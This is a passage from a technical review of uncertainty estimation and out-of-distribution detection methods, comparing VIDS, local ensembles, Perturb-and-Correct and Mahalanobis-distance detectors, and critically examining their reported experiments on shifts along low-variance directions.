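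At full weight, the prior would also distort ordinary predictions, because it adds two made-up labels for each real one. If 90% of the examples at some input belonged to one class, a flexible model would give that class a probability of only 63%. In their experiments, Slavutsky and Blei multiply the penalty for departing from the prior by 0.001 to 0.01, which nearly removes this effect. The multiplier makes little difference along a constant direction, because there are no data there to counteract the prior.

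The inference network also gives each weight an independent normal distribution, which can make it overconfident in the same way as mean-field variational inference. In the motivating example, with 500 training examples and standard normal priors, a rough calculation that holds β₁ fixed gives a standard deviation of about 0.7 for the score at x₂ = 3.5, compared with 2.7 under the exact posterior. Subtracting ½ from x₂ would solve the problem in this example, but VIDS works with learned features, which can be correlated in many ways.

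### Resampling a constant variable

Resampling leaves a constant variable constant in every synthetic environment, as with the bootstrapped ensembles in the previous section. If the variable varies slightly, its average varies even less between environments. In the mild spring, the average air temperature of 20 resampled hours typically differs from 15 °C by about 0.1 °C, and no environment contains a day at 38 °C.

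The paper's Proposition 3.1 divides the input space into bins and assumes that every bin with test inputs also contains training inputs. Under this assumption, given enough resamples of a suitable size, at least one will probably have nearly the same bin frequencies as the test data. The heatwave violates the assumption because no spring hour falls into a bin at 38 °C. One very wide temperature bin would formally satisfy it, but the training hours in that bin would still all be mild.

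An appendix extends the proposition to test inputs outside the training bins. The extension discards bins without training inputs and rescales the others, provided that the total difference between training and test frequencies is already smaller than the chosen tolerance. If the two distributions share no bins, that difference is 2, its maximum, and no bins remain to rescale.

The inference network therefore gets no training on changes in a variable that is constant in the training records. When such a variable changes, the network has to extrapolate, and its posterior could be wide or narrow. The embedding might not even reflect the change, because it comes from a network trained on the same records. If weight decay has removed that network's response to air temperature, a day at 38 °C has the same embedding, and therefore the same posterior, as a day at 15 °C with otherwise equal readings.

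### Experiments against distance-based methods

Slavutsky and Blei compare VIDS with three methods that base uncertainty on how far an input lies from the training data. SNGP, from *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), replaces a network's last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows with distance. It also restricts the earlier layers so that they roughly preserve distances between inputs. DUE, from *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021), also applies a Gaussian process to learned features and constrains the network to avoid mapping different inputs to the same features. DUL, from *Density Uncertainty Layers for Reliable Uncertainty Estimation* (2023), gives more uncertainty to inputs that are improbable under the training distribution.

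Two experiments use synthetic data with a single input and 500 training examples. In the regression task, the target equals the input plus noise that grows with the input. Training inputs run from 0 to 0.5 and test inputs from 0 to 1. In the classification task, the more likely class changes between 0.3 and 0.7, and inputs in that range appear only in the test data.

| | VIDS | DUL | DUE | SNGP |
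|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, root mean squared error | 0.068 | 0.081 | 0.110 | 0.488 |
| Classification, accuracy | 90.0% | 90.0% | 88.0% | 84.4% |
| Classification, calibration error | 0.011 | 0.018 | 0.034 | 0.099 |

VIDS had the best or joint best score on every measure. In the plots, it was the only method whose uncertainty had the right shape, rising with the input in the regression task and peaking inside the gap in the classification task. But the noise is what rises in the regression task, so that match is evidence more about how VIDS estimates aleatoric uncertainty than about how it handles missing data.

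SNGP's result looks more like a poor fit than a fair test of distance-based uncertainty. Its error is 0.488, whereas predicting the training mean for every test input would give an error of about 0.39. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, ranks SNGP among the strongest single-model methods and describes it as equal to a deep ensemble in calibration and in detecting unfamiliar inputs.

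The architecture may also have put SNGP at a disadvantage. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) presents the method for residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input. If the corrections are small enough, two different inputs can't have the same features, even if they differ only along a constant direction. The networks that Slavutsky and Blei describe have no residual connections, so their layers can give an input and its shifted version the same features.

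The real-data experiments cover two image collections and three tables of measurements:

| Data | Mostly in training | Mostly in testing |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Clean images (90%) | Images with defocus blur, glass blur or altered contrast (90%) |
| CelebA portraits | Faces with a chosen attribute, such as heavy makeup (90%) | Faces without it (90%) |
| Boston, Concrete and Wine, from UCI | The more spread-out of two clusters | The tighter cluster |

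For the UCI datasets on house prices, concrete strength and wine quality, Slavutsky and Blei used K-means, which groups examples around cluster centres. VIDS had the highest accuracy in all six image experiments and the lowest average error on all three UCI datasets. The paper shows these results only as plots of accuracy and error, which measure the quality of predictions, not of uncertainty estimates. The claim of better uncertainty estimates therefore depends on the two synthetic tasks.

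None of the scored experiments isolates a low-variance direction. The synthetic tasks have only one input, which varies widely in training. Defocus blur removes fine detail, which accounts for little of the variance in photographs, so the blur mostly moves images towards the mean along low-variance components instead of away from it. The UCI split separates groups that are far apart in the full dataset, and the test cluster is the more compact one.

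CelebA comes closest to a shift along a low-variance direction, since a face attribute present in 90% of training images varies less than one present in half. When the attribute's frequency falls from 90% to 10%, its mean falls by 0.8, or 2.7 training standard deviations. The shifts in the earlier heatwave and condenser examples were 46 and 10 standard deviations. The motivating logistic regression has a constant input, but Slavutsky and Blei only plot how the prior changes in that example and do not score VIDS on it.

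CelebA also shows how rarely resampling produces a large shift, even where the proposition's assumption holds. Each synthetic test set had 20 images. If 10% of the training images lack the attribute, the chance that at least half of a synthetic test set lacks it is about 7 in a million. VIDS drew ten of these sets at each of 50 training steps. The chance that any of the 500 came that close to the real test set was about 0.4%, so the higher accuracy must have another cause.

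### Adult and infant hearts

Fischer and Özkan Elsen trained VIDS-Seg to outline the left ventricle of the heart in ultrasound images of adults, and tested it on children. Infants were the only age group for which the outlines became clearly worse, by a similar amount for VIDS-Seg and for an ensemble of ten networks. The main measure of uncertainty was its correlation with the error across the pixels of an image:

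| | VIDS-Seg | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Infants | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| Older children | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Infants, after rescaling confidence on adult data | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Older children, after rescaling | 0.61 | 0.50 |

VIDS-Seg locates errors better, but its advantage is slightly larger for older children, whose hearts all the methods outlined well, so a better response to the shift is unlikely to be the main reason. The correlation also ignores the overall level of uncertainty, so an operator could not use it to tell whether VIDS-Seg was more uncertain about infants. Fischer and Özkan Elsen caution that the signal may not yet be good enough to use as an alert on its own.

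### Are distant inputs harder to predict?

Slavutsky and Blei object to fixed distances because some shifts harm predictions much more than others. They give the example of a logistic regression with one input, tested over the input's whole range. A model trained on data near the decision boundary still classifies distant inputs well. One trained only on data at the two extremes performs worse, because those data leave the boundary's location uncertain.

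The example shows that distance and difficulty are different, but part of the problem depends on the choice of distance. In the second case, the boundary may lie at the training mean, so distance from the mean would miss the gap, whereas distance from the nearest training example would reveal it. SNGP measures distance between learned features rather than a fixed distance in the input space. In the classification task, its uncertainty was correctly higher in the gap, although its predictions there were poor.

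The first case assumes that the classes do not change again further out, which the training data cannot confirm. This is true by construction for a logistic regression, but it may not hold for a real system.

Slavutsky and Blei argue that VIDS learns from the data which shifts reduce performance. In *Drift-Aware Uncertainty Quantification via a Functional Spectral-Newton Method*, Ramos, Fröhlich and colleagues also target changes that harm predictions. This goal is sensible when the training data contain labelled examples from the region that becomes common in use, as in the CelebA experiments. The training data contain no such examples along a constant direction, so VIDS cannot learn whether a change in that direction matters. A distance in the original inputs at least reflects the change, although, like leverage, it does not measure whether the change affects the target.

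## Building disagreement from a single trained network

Deep ensembles and VIDS both need extra training to estimate uncertainty. Two other methods start from one trained network and estimate how much its prediction at a new input could change while its fit to familiar data stays the same.

### Underspecification

Both methods build on underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many different predictors that perform about equally well on held-out data. The simplest case is a constant input, because the data don't determine its weights.

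The paper separates underspecification from structural failures, in which a misleading cue improves held-out accuracy. A pipeline with a structural failure should return models with the same defect every time, while an underspecified pipeline returns models that fail in different ways depending on arbitrary choices such as the random seed. Disagreement between retrained models can therefore reveal underspecification but not structural failures.

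Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long a person stays infectious. The early data determine only this difference. D'Amour and colleagues fitted a standard epidemic model to such data and obtained pairs of β and D that matched the observations equally well but predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. The optimiser's starting value of D determined which pair the fit produced.

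Correlated inputs have the same effect in real data. The same team built 1,000 linear models of eye pressure, each using different representatives from clusters of highly correlated genetic variants. The models performed similarly on British participants, but their performance varied far more on other participants. The rank correlation between the models' performance on the two groups was only 0.135.

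Neural networks that differed only in their random seed performed similarly on familiar kinds of data but varied more on unfamiliar ones. Across 50 networks trained on ImageNet, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test images and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones. In a separate test of ten networks that detect eye disease, two had nearly identical calibration on the four camera types in the training data, so checking calibration on held-out data from those four types could not have distinguished them, yet their calibration was clearly different on a fifth type.

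### Local ensembles

Training 50 networks to expose such differences takes a lot of compute. In *Detecting Underspecification with Local Ensembles*, Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019) look for these differences among weights close to those of a single trained network.

Training brings the network's weights to a minimum of the loss. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Its eigenvectors are directions in weight space, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss along them. Moving the weights along a direction with a large eigenvalue quickly worsens the fit to the training data, whereas moving them along a flat direction, where the eigenvalue is near zero, barely changes it.

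The method has three steps:

1. Find the m directions with the largest curvature. Madras and colleagues use the Lanczos iteration, which needs only products of the Hessian with vectors and so never has to store the whole matrix.
2. At the test input, compute the gradient g of the prediction with respect to the weights, which measures how much a small change in each weight would move the prediction.
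3. Remove the part of g that lies along the m curved directions. The length of the remainder is the score, ‖(I − UUᵀ)g‖, where the columns of U are those directions.

For small weight changes, the score is proportional to the standard deviation of the predictions across networks whose weights differ randomly along the flat directions. It requires no label for the test input.

In a linear model, g is the test input x, and the Hessian of the squared error is proportional to the covariance matrix of the training inputs, so the flat directions are the low-variance components. In the earlier two-input model with m = 1, a shift of 3 along x₁ scores 0 and a shift of 3 along x₂ scores 3. The second shift has a leverage of 900 because leverage divides by the tiny curvature along x₂. Madras and colleagues deliberately leave out this division because dividing by a curvature close to zero makes related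 methods unstable.

Without the division, the score depends heavily on m. With m = 2, both directions of the linear model count as curved and every input scores 0. With m = 0, the score is the input's distance from the training mean. Madras and colleagues leave a rule for choosing m to future work.

### Broken correlations and blind spots

Madras and colleagues first compared the score with the spread of predictions from 20 separately trained networks on four small tabular datasets. The correlation was 0.87 on wine quality, 0.76 on both house prices and abalone age, and 0.50 on diabetes progression. The score therefore captures much of the disagreement within an ensemble, at least for small networks and ordinary test points.

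Their next experiment isolates a low-variance direction unusually well. They added up to five new columns to each table, each a weighted average of two existing columns, so the difference between a new column and that average was constant. At test time, they sometimes drew the new columns' values independently, which kept each value ordinary on its own but broke the relation between the columns. For every number of added columns, the score detected these inputs better than three nearest-neighbour distances did. It also remained fairly robust when noise loosened the relation in training.

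This is good evidence that the method detects broken correlations, but the baselines were weak. All three used plain Euclidean distance, which gives a low-variance direction no extra weight. The experiment also measured only detection. The added columns contained no new information about the target, so high confidence would have been justified for a network that didn't use them.

The results were much less consistent on photographs. Madras and colleagues trained networks to recognise one attribute of a face, using only images in which a second attribute always had the same value. A network that learned "male", for example, saw men only with eyeglasses and women only without. When the two attributes differed, the four networks were wrong on 90% to 98% of images, compared with at most 6% on familiar combinations. The AUROCs for detecting the unfamiliar combinations were:

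| Target and correlated attribute | Score from predictions | Score from losses | Network's own confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male, eyeglasses | 0.364 | 0.770 | 0.738 |
| Male, hat | 0.544 | 0.684 | 0.677 |
| Attractive, eyeglasses | 0.519 | 0.454 | 0.461 |
| Attractive, hat | 0.582 | 0.456 | 0.433 |

The second column of scores uses the gradient of the loss instead of the gradient of the prediction, taking the smallest value over the possible labels. Neither version worked in every case, and a developer without shifted examples could not know which to choose. The loss version also closely tracked the network's own confidence, so part of its success may have little to do with flat directions.

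Madras and colleagues suggest that some networks had not reached a proper minimum, because their Hessians had sizeable negative eigenvalues. Memory also limits how many directions can be stored. These networks had 1.37 million weights, so storing the 3,000 directions takes about 16 GB at ordinary precision. The score treats the remaining 1.367 million directions as equally flat.

SCOD, a method from *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Sharma, Azizan and Pavone, 2021), avoids negative eigenvalues by replacing the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a change in the weights alters the predicted distributions on the training data. *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score* (2024) describes the SCOD and local-ensemble scores as extremely similar and the Fisher matrix as the better choice.

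### Perturb-and-Correct

Local ensembles and SCOD return a score, not a set of alternative predictions. Quint (2026), in *Perturb and Correct*, constructs actual networks that match the original on familiar data. Each member starts as a copy of the trained network:

1. Add random changes to the weights of one hidden layer. This alters the layer's activations, the numbers that it passes on.
2. Run a calibration set, taken from the training data, through both the original and the changed layer.
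3. Refit the next layer so that its outputs on the calibration set match the original ones as closely as possible.

If h(x) and h̃(x) are the original and changed activations, and W₀ and b₀ are the next layer's original weights and biases, the refit chooses W and b to minimise

Σₓ ‖W h̃(x) + b − (W₀ h(x) + b₀)‖² + λ‖W − W₀‖² + λ‖b − b₀‖²

The sum runs over the calibration examples. The last two terms are a ridge penalty that keeps the repaired layer close to the original. The refit uses no labels because its targets are the network's own internal outputs. Repeating the procedure with new random changes yields an ensemble, and each member can use a different random subset of the calibration data.

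In a simple example, a neuron computes 2x₁ and the next layer multiplies it by 3, so the output is 6x₁. A second input, x₂, was 0 in every calibration example. One member's random changes make the neuron compute 2.5x₁ + 0.4x₂ instead. If we ignore the small penalty, the refit replaces the 3 with 2.4, which restores 6x₁ exactly on the calibration data. Another member's neuron computes 2x₁ − 0.3x₂, and its next layer still multiplies by 3.

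If x₂ then moves to 3, the first member's output is 2.9 higher than the original network's, and the second member's is 2.7 lower. Both repairs were perfect on the calibration data, but neither transfers, because the effect of the random weight on x₂ never appeared in those data.

Quint calls the part of the activation change that the refit cannot reconstruct the transfer defect. It equals the change at the test input minus a weighted sum of the changes at the calibration examples. The resulting error in the next layer's output is at most

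‖Θ‖ (δ + Δ√h)

Here ‖Θ‖ is the largest factor by which the original next layer can stretch a vector, δ is the size of the activation change at the test input, and Δ is the total size of the changes over the calibration set. The last factor, h, is the leverage of the test input, computed from the changed activations with the ridge penalty included. If an input lies far out along a direction in which these activations hardly varied, its leverage is high, so the bound allows a large error there.

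The bound does not guarantee disagreement at high leverage, and it explains only part of the agreement at low leverage. Even if h were zero, the bound would allow an error of ‖Θ‖δ. The exact formula for the transfer defect is more informative, and it matched the measured errors to about 13 digits in Quint's numerical checks.

### Simulated robots

Quint tested the method in 11 environments from the physics simulator MuJoCo, with bodies such as a four-legged "ant". The networks learned to predict each body's motion from records of skilled control. For the most distant shift, Quint replaced the skilled actions with random ones. It used no shifted data to build the ensembles or choose their settings.

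Averaged over environments, Perturb-and-Correct ranked first of six methods on NLL and AUROC under the distant shift, winning 8 and 9 of the 11 environments. It also ranked first on the correlation between stated variance and squared error. In the table, each cell gives the value for a deep ensemble first and for Perturb-and-Correct second:

| Environment | Error on familiar data (RMSE) | NLL, random actions | AUROC, random actions |
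|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.60 / 0.29 | 14.4 / 1.5 | 0.579 / 0.993 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.3 / 1.8 | 9.7 / 3.7 | 0.969 / 0.986 |
| Hopper | 0.17 / 0.22 | 2.6 / 0.8 | 0.903 / 0.979 |
| Swimmer | 0.03 / 0.05 | 3.5 / 1.7 | 0.998 / 0.990 |
| Humanoid | 51.8 / 27.2 | 4.2 / 3.3 | 0.285 / 0.837 |

The deep ensembles had 5 members and the Perturb-and-Correct ensembles had 50, so the comparison does not show which method uses each member better. The large differences in familiar error for Ant and Humanoid are also odd, because the repair is meant to preserve the original predictions, not to halve their error. Some of the improvement in NLL in those environments may come from better predictions.

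The AUROCs also reflect the noise that members predict, not just their disagreement. Quint ranked inputs by total predictive variance, which adds that noise to the spread between members. A network that predicts more noise under random actions would get a higher AUROC even if its members agreed.

This choice might also explain why SCOD did poorly. Its average AUROC was 0.512 on the same trained networks, compared with 0.920 for Perturb-and-Correct. On Hopper, SCOD scored 0.028, which means it almost always ranked shifted inputs as more familiar than ordinary ones. SCOD's score measures changes in the prediction relative to the predicted noise, so if the network predicts much more noise for an unfamiliar input, the same change counts for less and the score can fall.

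### Photographs and cost

On CIFAR-10, Quint perturbed a convolutional layer in a ResNet-18 and refitted the next layer. The task was to separate CIFAR-10 test images from images in similar datasets ("near") and from very different images, such as digits and textures ("far").

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC, near | AUROC, far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturb-and-Correct, 50 members | 95.6% | 0.916 | 0.951 |
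| Deep ensemble, 5 members | 96.6% | 0.911 | 0.946 |
| SWAG | 95.4% | 0.900 | 0.942 |
| SCOD | 95.7% | 0.897 | 0.926 |

Perturb-and-Correct detected unfamiliar images slightly better than the deep ensemble but was less accurate on familiar ones. As in the earlier image tests, the shift is not confined to low-variance directions.

Accuracy depended heavily on the size of the random changes. It was 95.6% at the selected scale, about 35% at twice that scale, and 10%, no better than guessing, at four times that scale. A developer can use familiar data to find how large the changes can be before accuracy falls too far.

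The main advantage of Perturb-and-Correct is that its ensemble is quick to build. Training one ResNet-18 took 8,010 seconds, and building the 50 members added at most about 100. Quint compares this with about 400,500 seconds to train 50 separate networks. However, the deep ensemble in the accuracy table had only five members, which would take about 40,000 seconds to train, so for the reported results Perturb-and-Correct is about 5 times faster, rather than 50.

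Making predictions takes no less computation. With 50 members each, the two methods took 7.5 and 7.3 milliseconds per image. A five-member ensemble needs about a tenth of that computation, so an operator who makes millions of forecasts could use up the computation saved in building the members. Sharing the layers before the perturbed one can reduce the computation per forecast. On a large image transformer, where Quint changed only the last block, 20 members ran nearly as fast as the original network.

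The transformer experiment also compared results with and without the refit, using the same random changes. On ImageNet, the refit raised the AUROC from 0.725 to 0.765 for near images and from 0.844 to 0.879 for far ones.

### Shifts that leave the members in agreement

Quint states that an arbitrary shift need not increase disagreement, and the neuron example shows one reason. If x₁ moves to ten times its calibration range, both members still give exactly 6x₁, because the repair for x₁ transfers perfectly. If the true target levels off or reverses in that range, both members will make the same error.

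Humanoid may be a case of this kind. In a separate study with 27 random seeds, its AUROC was 0.570 for a mild shift, 0.522 for a moderate one and 0.343 for random actions, so uncertainty tended to be lower on the most distant data. The main comparison, which used ten seeds and a different protocol, gave 0.837 for random actions. Quint reports both figures without explaining the difference. Random actions could produce motion that is easier to predict, so lower uncertainty could be appropriate, but any conclusion about Humanoid is unsafe because the result reverses between protocols.

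In a wider layer, other neurons may also respond to x₂, and the refit can use them to cancel the random weight even if x₂ varied only slightly in the calibration data. For a linear layer with one such neuron, roughly λ/(λ + S) of the random effect remains, where S is the sum of the squared values of x₂ over the calibration set. With 1,000 examples, a standard deviation of 0.01 and λ = 0.01, S is 0.1 and only about 9% of the effect remains.

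A Bayesian linear model with a unit prior and 1,000 examples of the same spread, but with a noise variance of 1, would keep 95% of its prior standard deviation for that coefficient. The refit differs because its targets are noise-free, so even a tiny variation in x₂ is enough to learn the repair. The members then agree about how the original network responds to x₂, although that response may be mostly noise. This calculation assumes a linear layer, and the kinks in a ReLU network could leave more disagreement.

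Quint's measurements on the image transformer are consistent with this concern. The members' responses were concentrated along the high-variance components of the network's final features. The 96 components with the lowest variance, an eighth of the total, accounted for only 4.7% of the response. Quint did not test shifts along individual input directions.

The members can also fail to disagree because information is lost in the layers they share, which come before the perturbed layer. If weight decay has removed those layers' response to air temperature, then, as with VIDS, a heatwave that leaves the other readings unchanged affects neither the members' predictions nor their spread.

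The members' failure to disagree in this situation follows directly from the construction. We can only infer that it would occur in a practical network, because neither Quint nor Madras and colleagues tested a network that had discarded a known low-variance input. The CIFAR-10 ensemble would be vulnerable because it perturbs only the final stage of the network. Quint chose that stage because it had the best NLL on familiar validation images, but that score doesn't show what the earlier layers have discarded.

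The MuJoCo ensembles also perturb the first hidden layer, which receives the inputs directly. The random changes would give a discarded input new weights. If that input was exactly constant in the calibration data, the refit could not cancel the new weights, and the ensemble members would disagree when the input changed. But the amount of disagreement would depend on the perturbation scale, much as a deep ensemble's depends on its initial weights.

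Local ensembles should respond to a discarded input without any random changes. The gradient with respect to a first-layer weight is the input's value times the neuron's influence on the prediction, so it can be large even when the weight is zero. If the inputs are centred, the heatwave would therefore raise the score as long as the affected neurons still influence the output. An irrelevant speckle in the corner of an MNIST digit would raise it for the same reason.

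## Mahalanobis distance and low-variance feature components

Local ensembles avoid dividing by small curvatures because this can make a score unstable. Many detectors of unfamiliar inputs use the Mahalanobis distance as their score, which includes a similar division. It measures how far an input lies from the training mean, in training standard deviations along each principal component.

Let z be the input minus the training mean, and let uᵢ and λᵢ be the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the training covariance matrix Σ. The squared distance is

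d² = zᵀΣ⁻¹z = Σᵢ (uᵢ·z)²/λᵢ

A displacement of 0.3 contributes 0.09 to d² along a component with variance 1, but 900 along a component with variance 0.0001. In the condenser example, the hour when air temperature and exhaust pressure depart from their usual correlation has d² = 2/0.02 = 100. An hour with both readings one standard deviation above their means has d² = 2/1.98, or about 1.

For centred inputs, leverage equals d²/n, so the epistemic variance of a least-squares prediction is σ²d²/n. The Mahalanobis distance d does not shrink as the training set grows. In the two-input linear model, a shift of 3 along x₂ is 300 standard deviations whether there are 100 training examples or a million, but the least-squares variance falls from 900 to 0.09. The distance measures how unusual an input is, which is different from how uncertain its effect is given the training data.

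### Features instead of inputs

Most studies apply the distance to a network's internal features, usually the outputs of the layer before the final one, rather than to the raw inputs. In the standard version for classifiers, the developer fits a normal distribution to the features of each class, with one covariance matrix shared by all classes. The score is the smallest squared distance from an input's features to any class mean.

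This kind of detector misses shifts along input directions that the network no longer responds to. As with VIDS, if weight decay has removed the network's response to air temperature, a heatwave that leaves the other readings unchanged does not change the score.

A low-variance component of the features is a combination of the network's outputs, and it need not correspond to any input that barely varied. Experiments on features can therefore show how the Mahalanobis distance behaves along directions that the network preserved, but not whether the network preserved a given environmental variable.

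### Components that do not help classification

In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) split the 512 final features of a CIFAR-10 classifier into principal components. A logistic regression on the first nine components classified 94.1% of images correctly, the same as with all 512. With only components 10 to 512, accuracy was 20.5%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing.

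Those nearly useless components were still good at detecting photographs of street numbers. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.941 with components 10 to 512, 0.939 with all components and 0.881 with the first nine. Euclidean distance had an AUROC of 0.893.

The two experiments used slightly different components, because the detector subtracted the nearest class mean and the classifier did not. Kamoi and Kobayashi also tested a detector that ignores classes, which matches the classification experiment. Components 10 to 512 again scored 0.939. They concluded that the distance uses different information from a classifier's confidence. Combining the distance with a confidence-based score improved detection in most of their tests.

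*Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (Rippel, Mertens and Merhof, 2020) reports similar evidence from industrial inspection. It tests defect detection on 15 categories of images, using features from networks trained on ImageNet. On the best layer of one network, Euclidean distance had an AUROC of 0.829. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation raised this only to 0.851, while the full Mahalanobis distance reached 0.967. Most of the gain came from accounting for correlations between features, and the components that separated defective from normal images were those with little variance in normal images.

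### When low-variance components add noise

In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) found the opposite on a harder task. They trained a network on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and tested whether the distance could detect CIFAR-10 photographs, which look similar but show other kinds of object. The CIFAR-10 images had clearly larger distances than the CIFAR-100 images along the 120 components with the highest variance. Along the remaining components, the two sets had similar distances, and these components added so much to the total distance that they hid the difference.

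The table compares AUROCs from the two image studies:

| Components used | CIFAR-10 network, street numbers | CIFAR-100 network, CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-variance components only | 0.881 (first 9) | 0.797 (first 76) |
| All components | 0.939 | 0.750 |
| All components, ignoring classes | 0.939 | 0.529 |

Ren and colleagues chose 76 components because that number gave the best result on the test, so a developer without shifted data would probably do worse. When they instead removed components from the high-variance end, detection got worse.

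A component can add noise because even familiar inputs vary along it. If the features follow a normal distribution, each component contributes 1 to a familiar input's squared distance on average, with a variance of 2. Dividing by λᵢ gives every component the same amount of noise, however little it varied in training.

Ren and colleagues illustrated this with a simulation in 1,024 dimensions. Two classes had means of −1 and 1 in the first dimension, with a standard deviation of 0.25, and all inputs had the same distribution in the other 1,023. The unfamiliar inputs were centred at −3 and 3, eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean, which adds 64 to their squared distance. But the other dimensions add noise to the squared distance, with a standard deviation of √(2 × 1,023), or about 45. The expected AUROC is therefore about 0.83, and the simulation gave 0.831.

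Many weak components can help in the street-number test for the same arithmetic reason. If 503 independent components each contributed only 14% more on average for unfamiliar inputs, their sum would have an AUROC of about 0.94. Real features are neither independent nor exactly normal, so the necessary difference is probably larger. The two findings are still compatible, because the low-variance components deviated slightly more for street numbers than for familiar images, but hardly more for CIFAR-10 photographs.

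### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Ren and colleagues proposed subtracting the components that all classes share. Their relative Mahalanobis distance for class k is

RMDₖ(z) = MDₖ(z) − MD₀(z)

Here z is the uncentred feature vector, MDₖ is the squared distance to the mean of class k, and MD₀ is the squared distance under a single normal distribution fitted to all the training data without labels. The score is the smallest RMDₖ over the classes. If a component has the same mean and variance in every class, it adds nearly equal amounts to MDₖ and MD₀, and these nearly cancel. In the simulation, this removed the noise from the 1,023 shared dimensions and raised the AUROC to 1. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, using this score raised the AUROC from 0.750 to 0.811.

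The gain depended on how the network had been trained. The rows below for language and vision models compare the same kind of network before and after fine-tuning on the task's labels.

| Network and test | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, DNA from unfamiliar bacteria | 0.531 | 0.690 |
| Language model, unfamiliar user requests, before fine-tuning | 0.755 | 0.920 |
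| Language model, same test, after fine-tuning | 0.979 | 0.976 |
| Vision model, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, before fine-tuning | 0.672 | 0.799 |
| Vision model, same test, after fine-tuning | 0.944 | 0.931 |

Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removed features that did not help distinguish classes. Removing them would make the ordinary Mahalanobis distance less noisy, but it could also remove the network's response to an environmental variable.

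The DNA network also shows that held-out accuracy is a poor guide for choosing a detector. Between 50,000 and 500,000 training steps, its test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%, while the AUROC of the ordinary distance fell from 0.662 to 0.531. The AUROC of the relative distance rose along with accuracy.

Subtracting MD₀ from MDₖ can remove the signal an operator needs to detect a shift in a neglected environmental variable. Suppose a feature component follows air temperature and has the same mean and small variance in every class. A shift of ten standard deviations adds 100 to MDₖ and about 100 to MD₀, so the relative distance barely changes. Regression has no classes, and treating all the data as one group makes the two terms equal, so the score is zero for every input.

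### Component tests across vision models

Low-variance components are often irrelevant to the classes, but not always. In *Dissecting Mahalanobis*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) tested how much the useful components depend on the network. They tested detection with more than 20 publicly available vision models, using ImageNet as the familiar data and five collections of unfamiliar images.

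For selected models, they computed the distance using a growing set of components, once adding them from highest variance to lowest and once from lowest to highest. At each step they measured the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, which is the share of one group that falls on the wrong side of a threshold when 95% of the other group falls on the right side, so lower is better.

The number of components that gave the best result ranged from a few to nearly all, depending on the model. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with about 21,000 classes, did best with only the lower-variance half of the components. Its high-variance components made detection worse, the reverse of what Ren and colleagues had found.

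The relative distance still reduced the same transformer's average false positive rate from 53.2% to 39.8%. This may be because the transformer's noisiest components varied a lot but were distributed similarly in every class, so either dropping or subtracting them would help. For DINOv2, a model trained without labels, the relative distance raised the rate from 33.8% to 41.4%. A developer could not safely choose between the two distances from the method's name alone.

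Janiak and colleagues also measured how far unfamiliar images lay from familiar ones along each component. A larger average separation did not reliably mean better detection. One version of the BEiTv2 model had greater separation than another but equal or worse detection. An average does not reflect the spread of the scores, and a few very distant images can raise it without making the typical image easier to detect.

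Two properties of the familiar features were more informative when combined. They are local intrinsic dimensionality, which is roughly the number of directions in which neighbouring inputs differ, and how steeply the variance within classes declines from one component to the next. Across models, their product had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the performance of the ordinary Mahalanobis distance. A developer can compute both properties without shifted data, so they are useful for comparing networks. But the correlation was measured on photographs of unfamiliar objects and scenes, and it doesn't show that a network has preserved a particular low-variance input.

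### Reconstruction residuals in medical images

In *MaRS*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026) apply the distance after removing the part of the features that follows familiar patterns. They train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on the features of familiar images. If ẑ is the reconstruction of the features z, the residual is r = z − ẑ, and the score is rᵀΣ⁻¹r, where Σ is now the covariance of the residuals on familiar images. The method needs no class labels.

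Over 90% of the variance in the residuals lay in fewer than a third of their components. To see where shifted images differed, Di Salvo and colleagues trained the autoencoder on images of tissue samples and tested it on images of breast cells collected with a fine needle. For each component, they divided the average squared residual of the shifted images by that of the familiar ones. On average, this ratio was 1.64 times as large for the low-variance components as for the high-variance ones.

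They then compared MaRS with the same autoencoder scored by plain residual length, and with Mahalanobis++, a version of the ordinary distance that first rescales all feature vectors to the same length. The AUROCs were:

| Test | Plain residual length | Mahalanobis++ | MaRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue images from other scanners | 0.865 | 0.926 | 0.934 |
| Tissue from other cancers, species and settings | 0.778 | 0.838 | 0.834 |
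| Images from unrelated medical uses | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Chest X-rays of children, after training on adults | 0.927 | 0.931 | 0.940 |
| Unfamiliar kinds of skin lesion | 0.509 | 0.572 | 0.592 |
| Average | 0.816 | 0.853 | 0.860 |

Dividing by the variance clearly helped the autoencoder, but gave it only a small advantage over Mahalanobis++. The explanation is less certain than the ranking because it relies on a component analysis of breast-cell images. These belong to the group of unrelated medical uses, which plain residual length already detected almost perfectly. Di Salvo and colleagues did not report the same analysis for scanners or children's X-rays, where the methods differed more.

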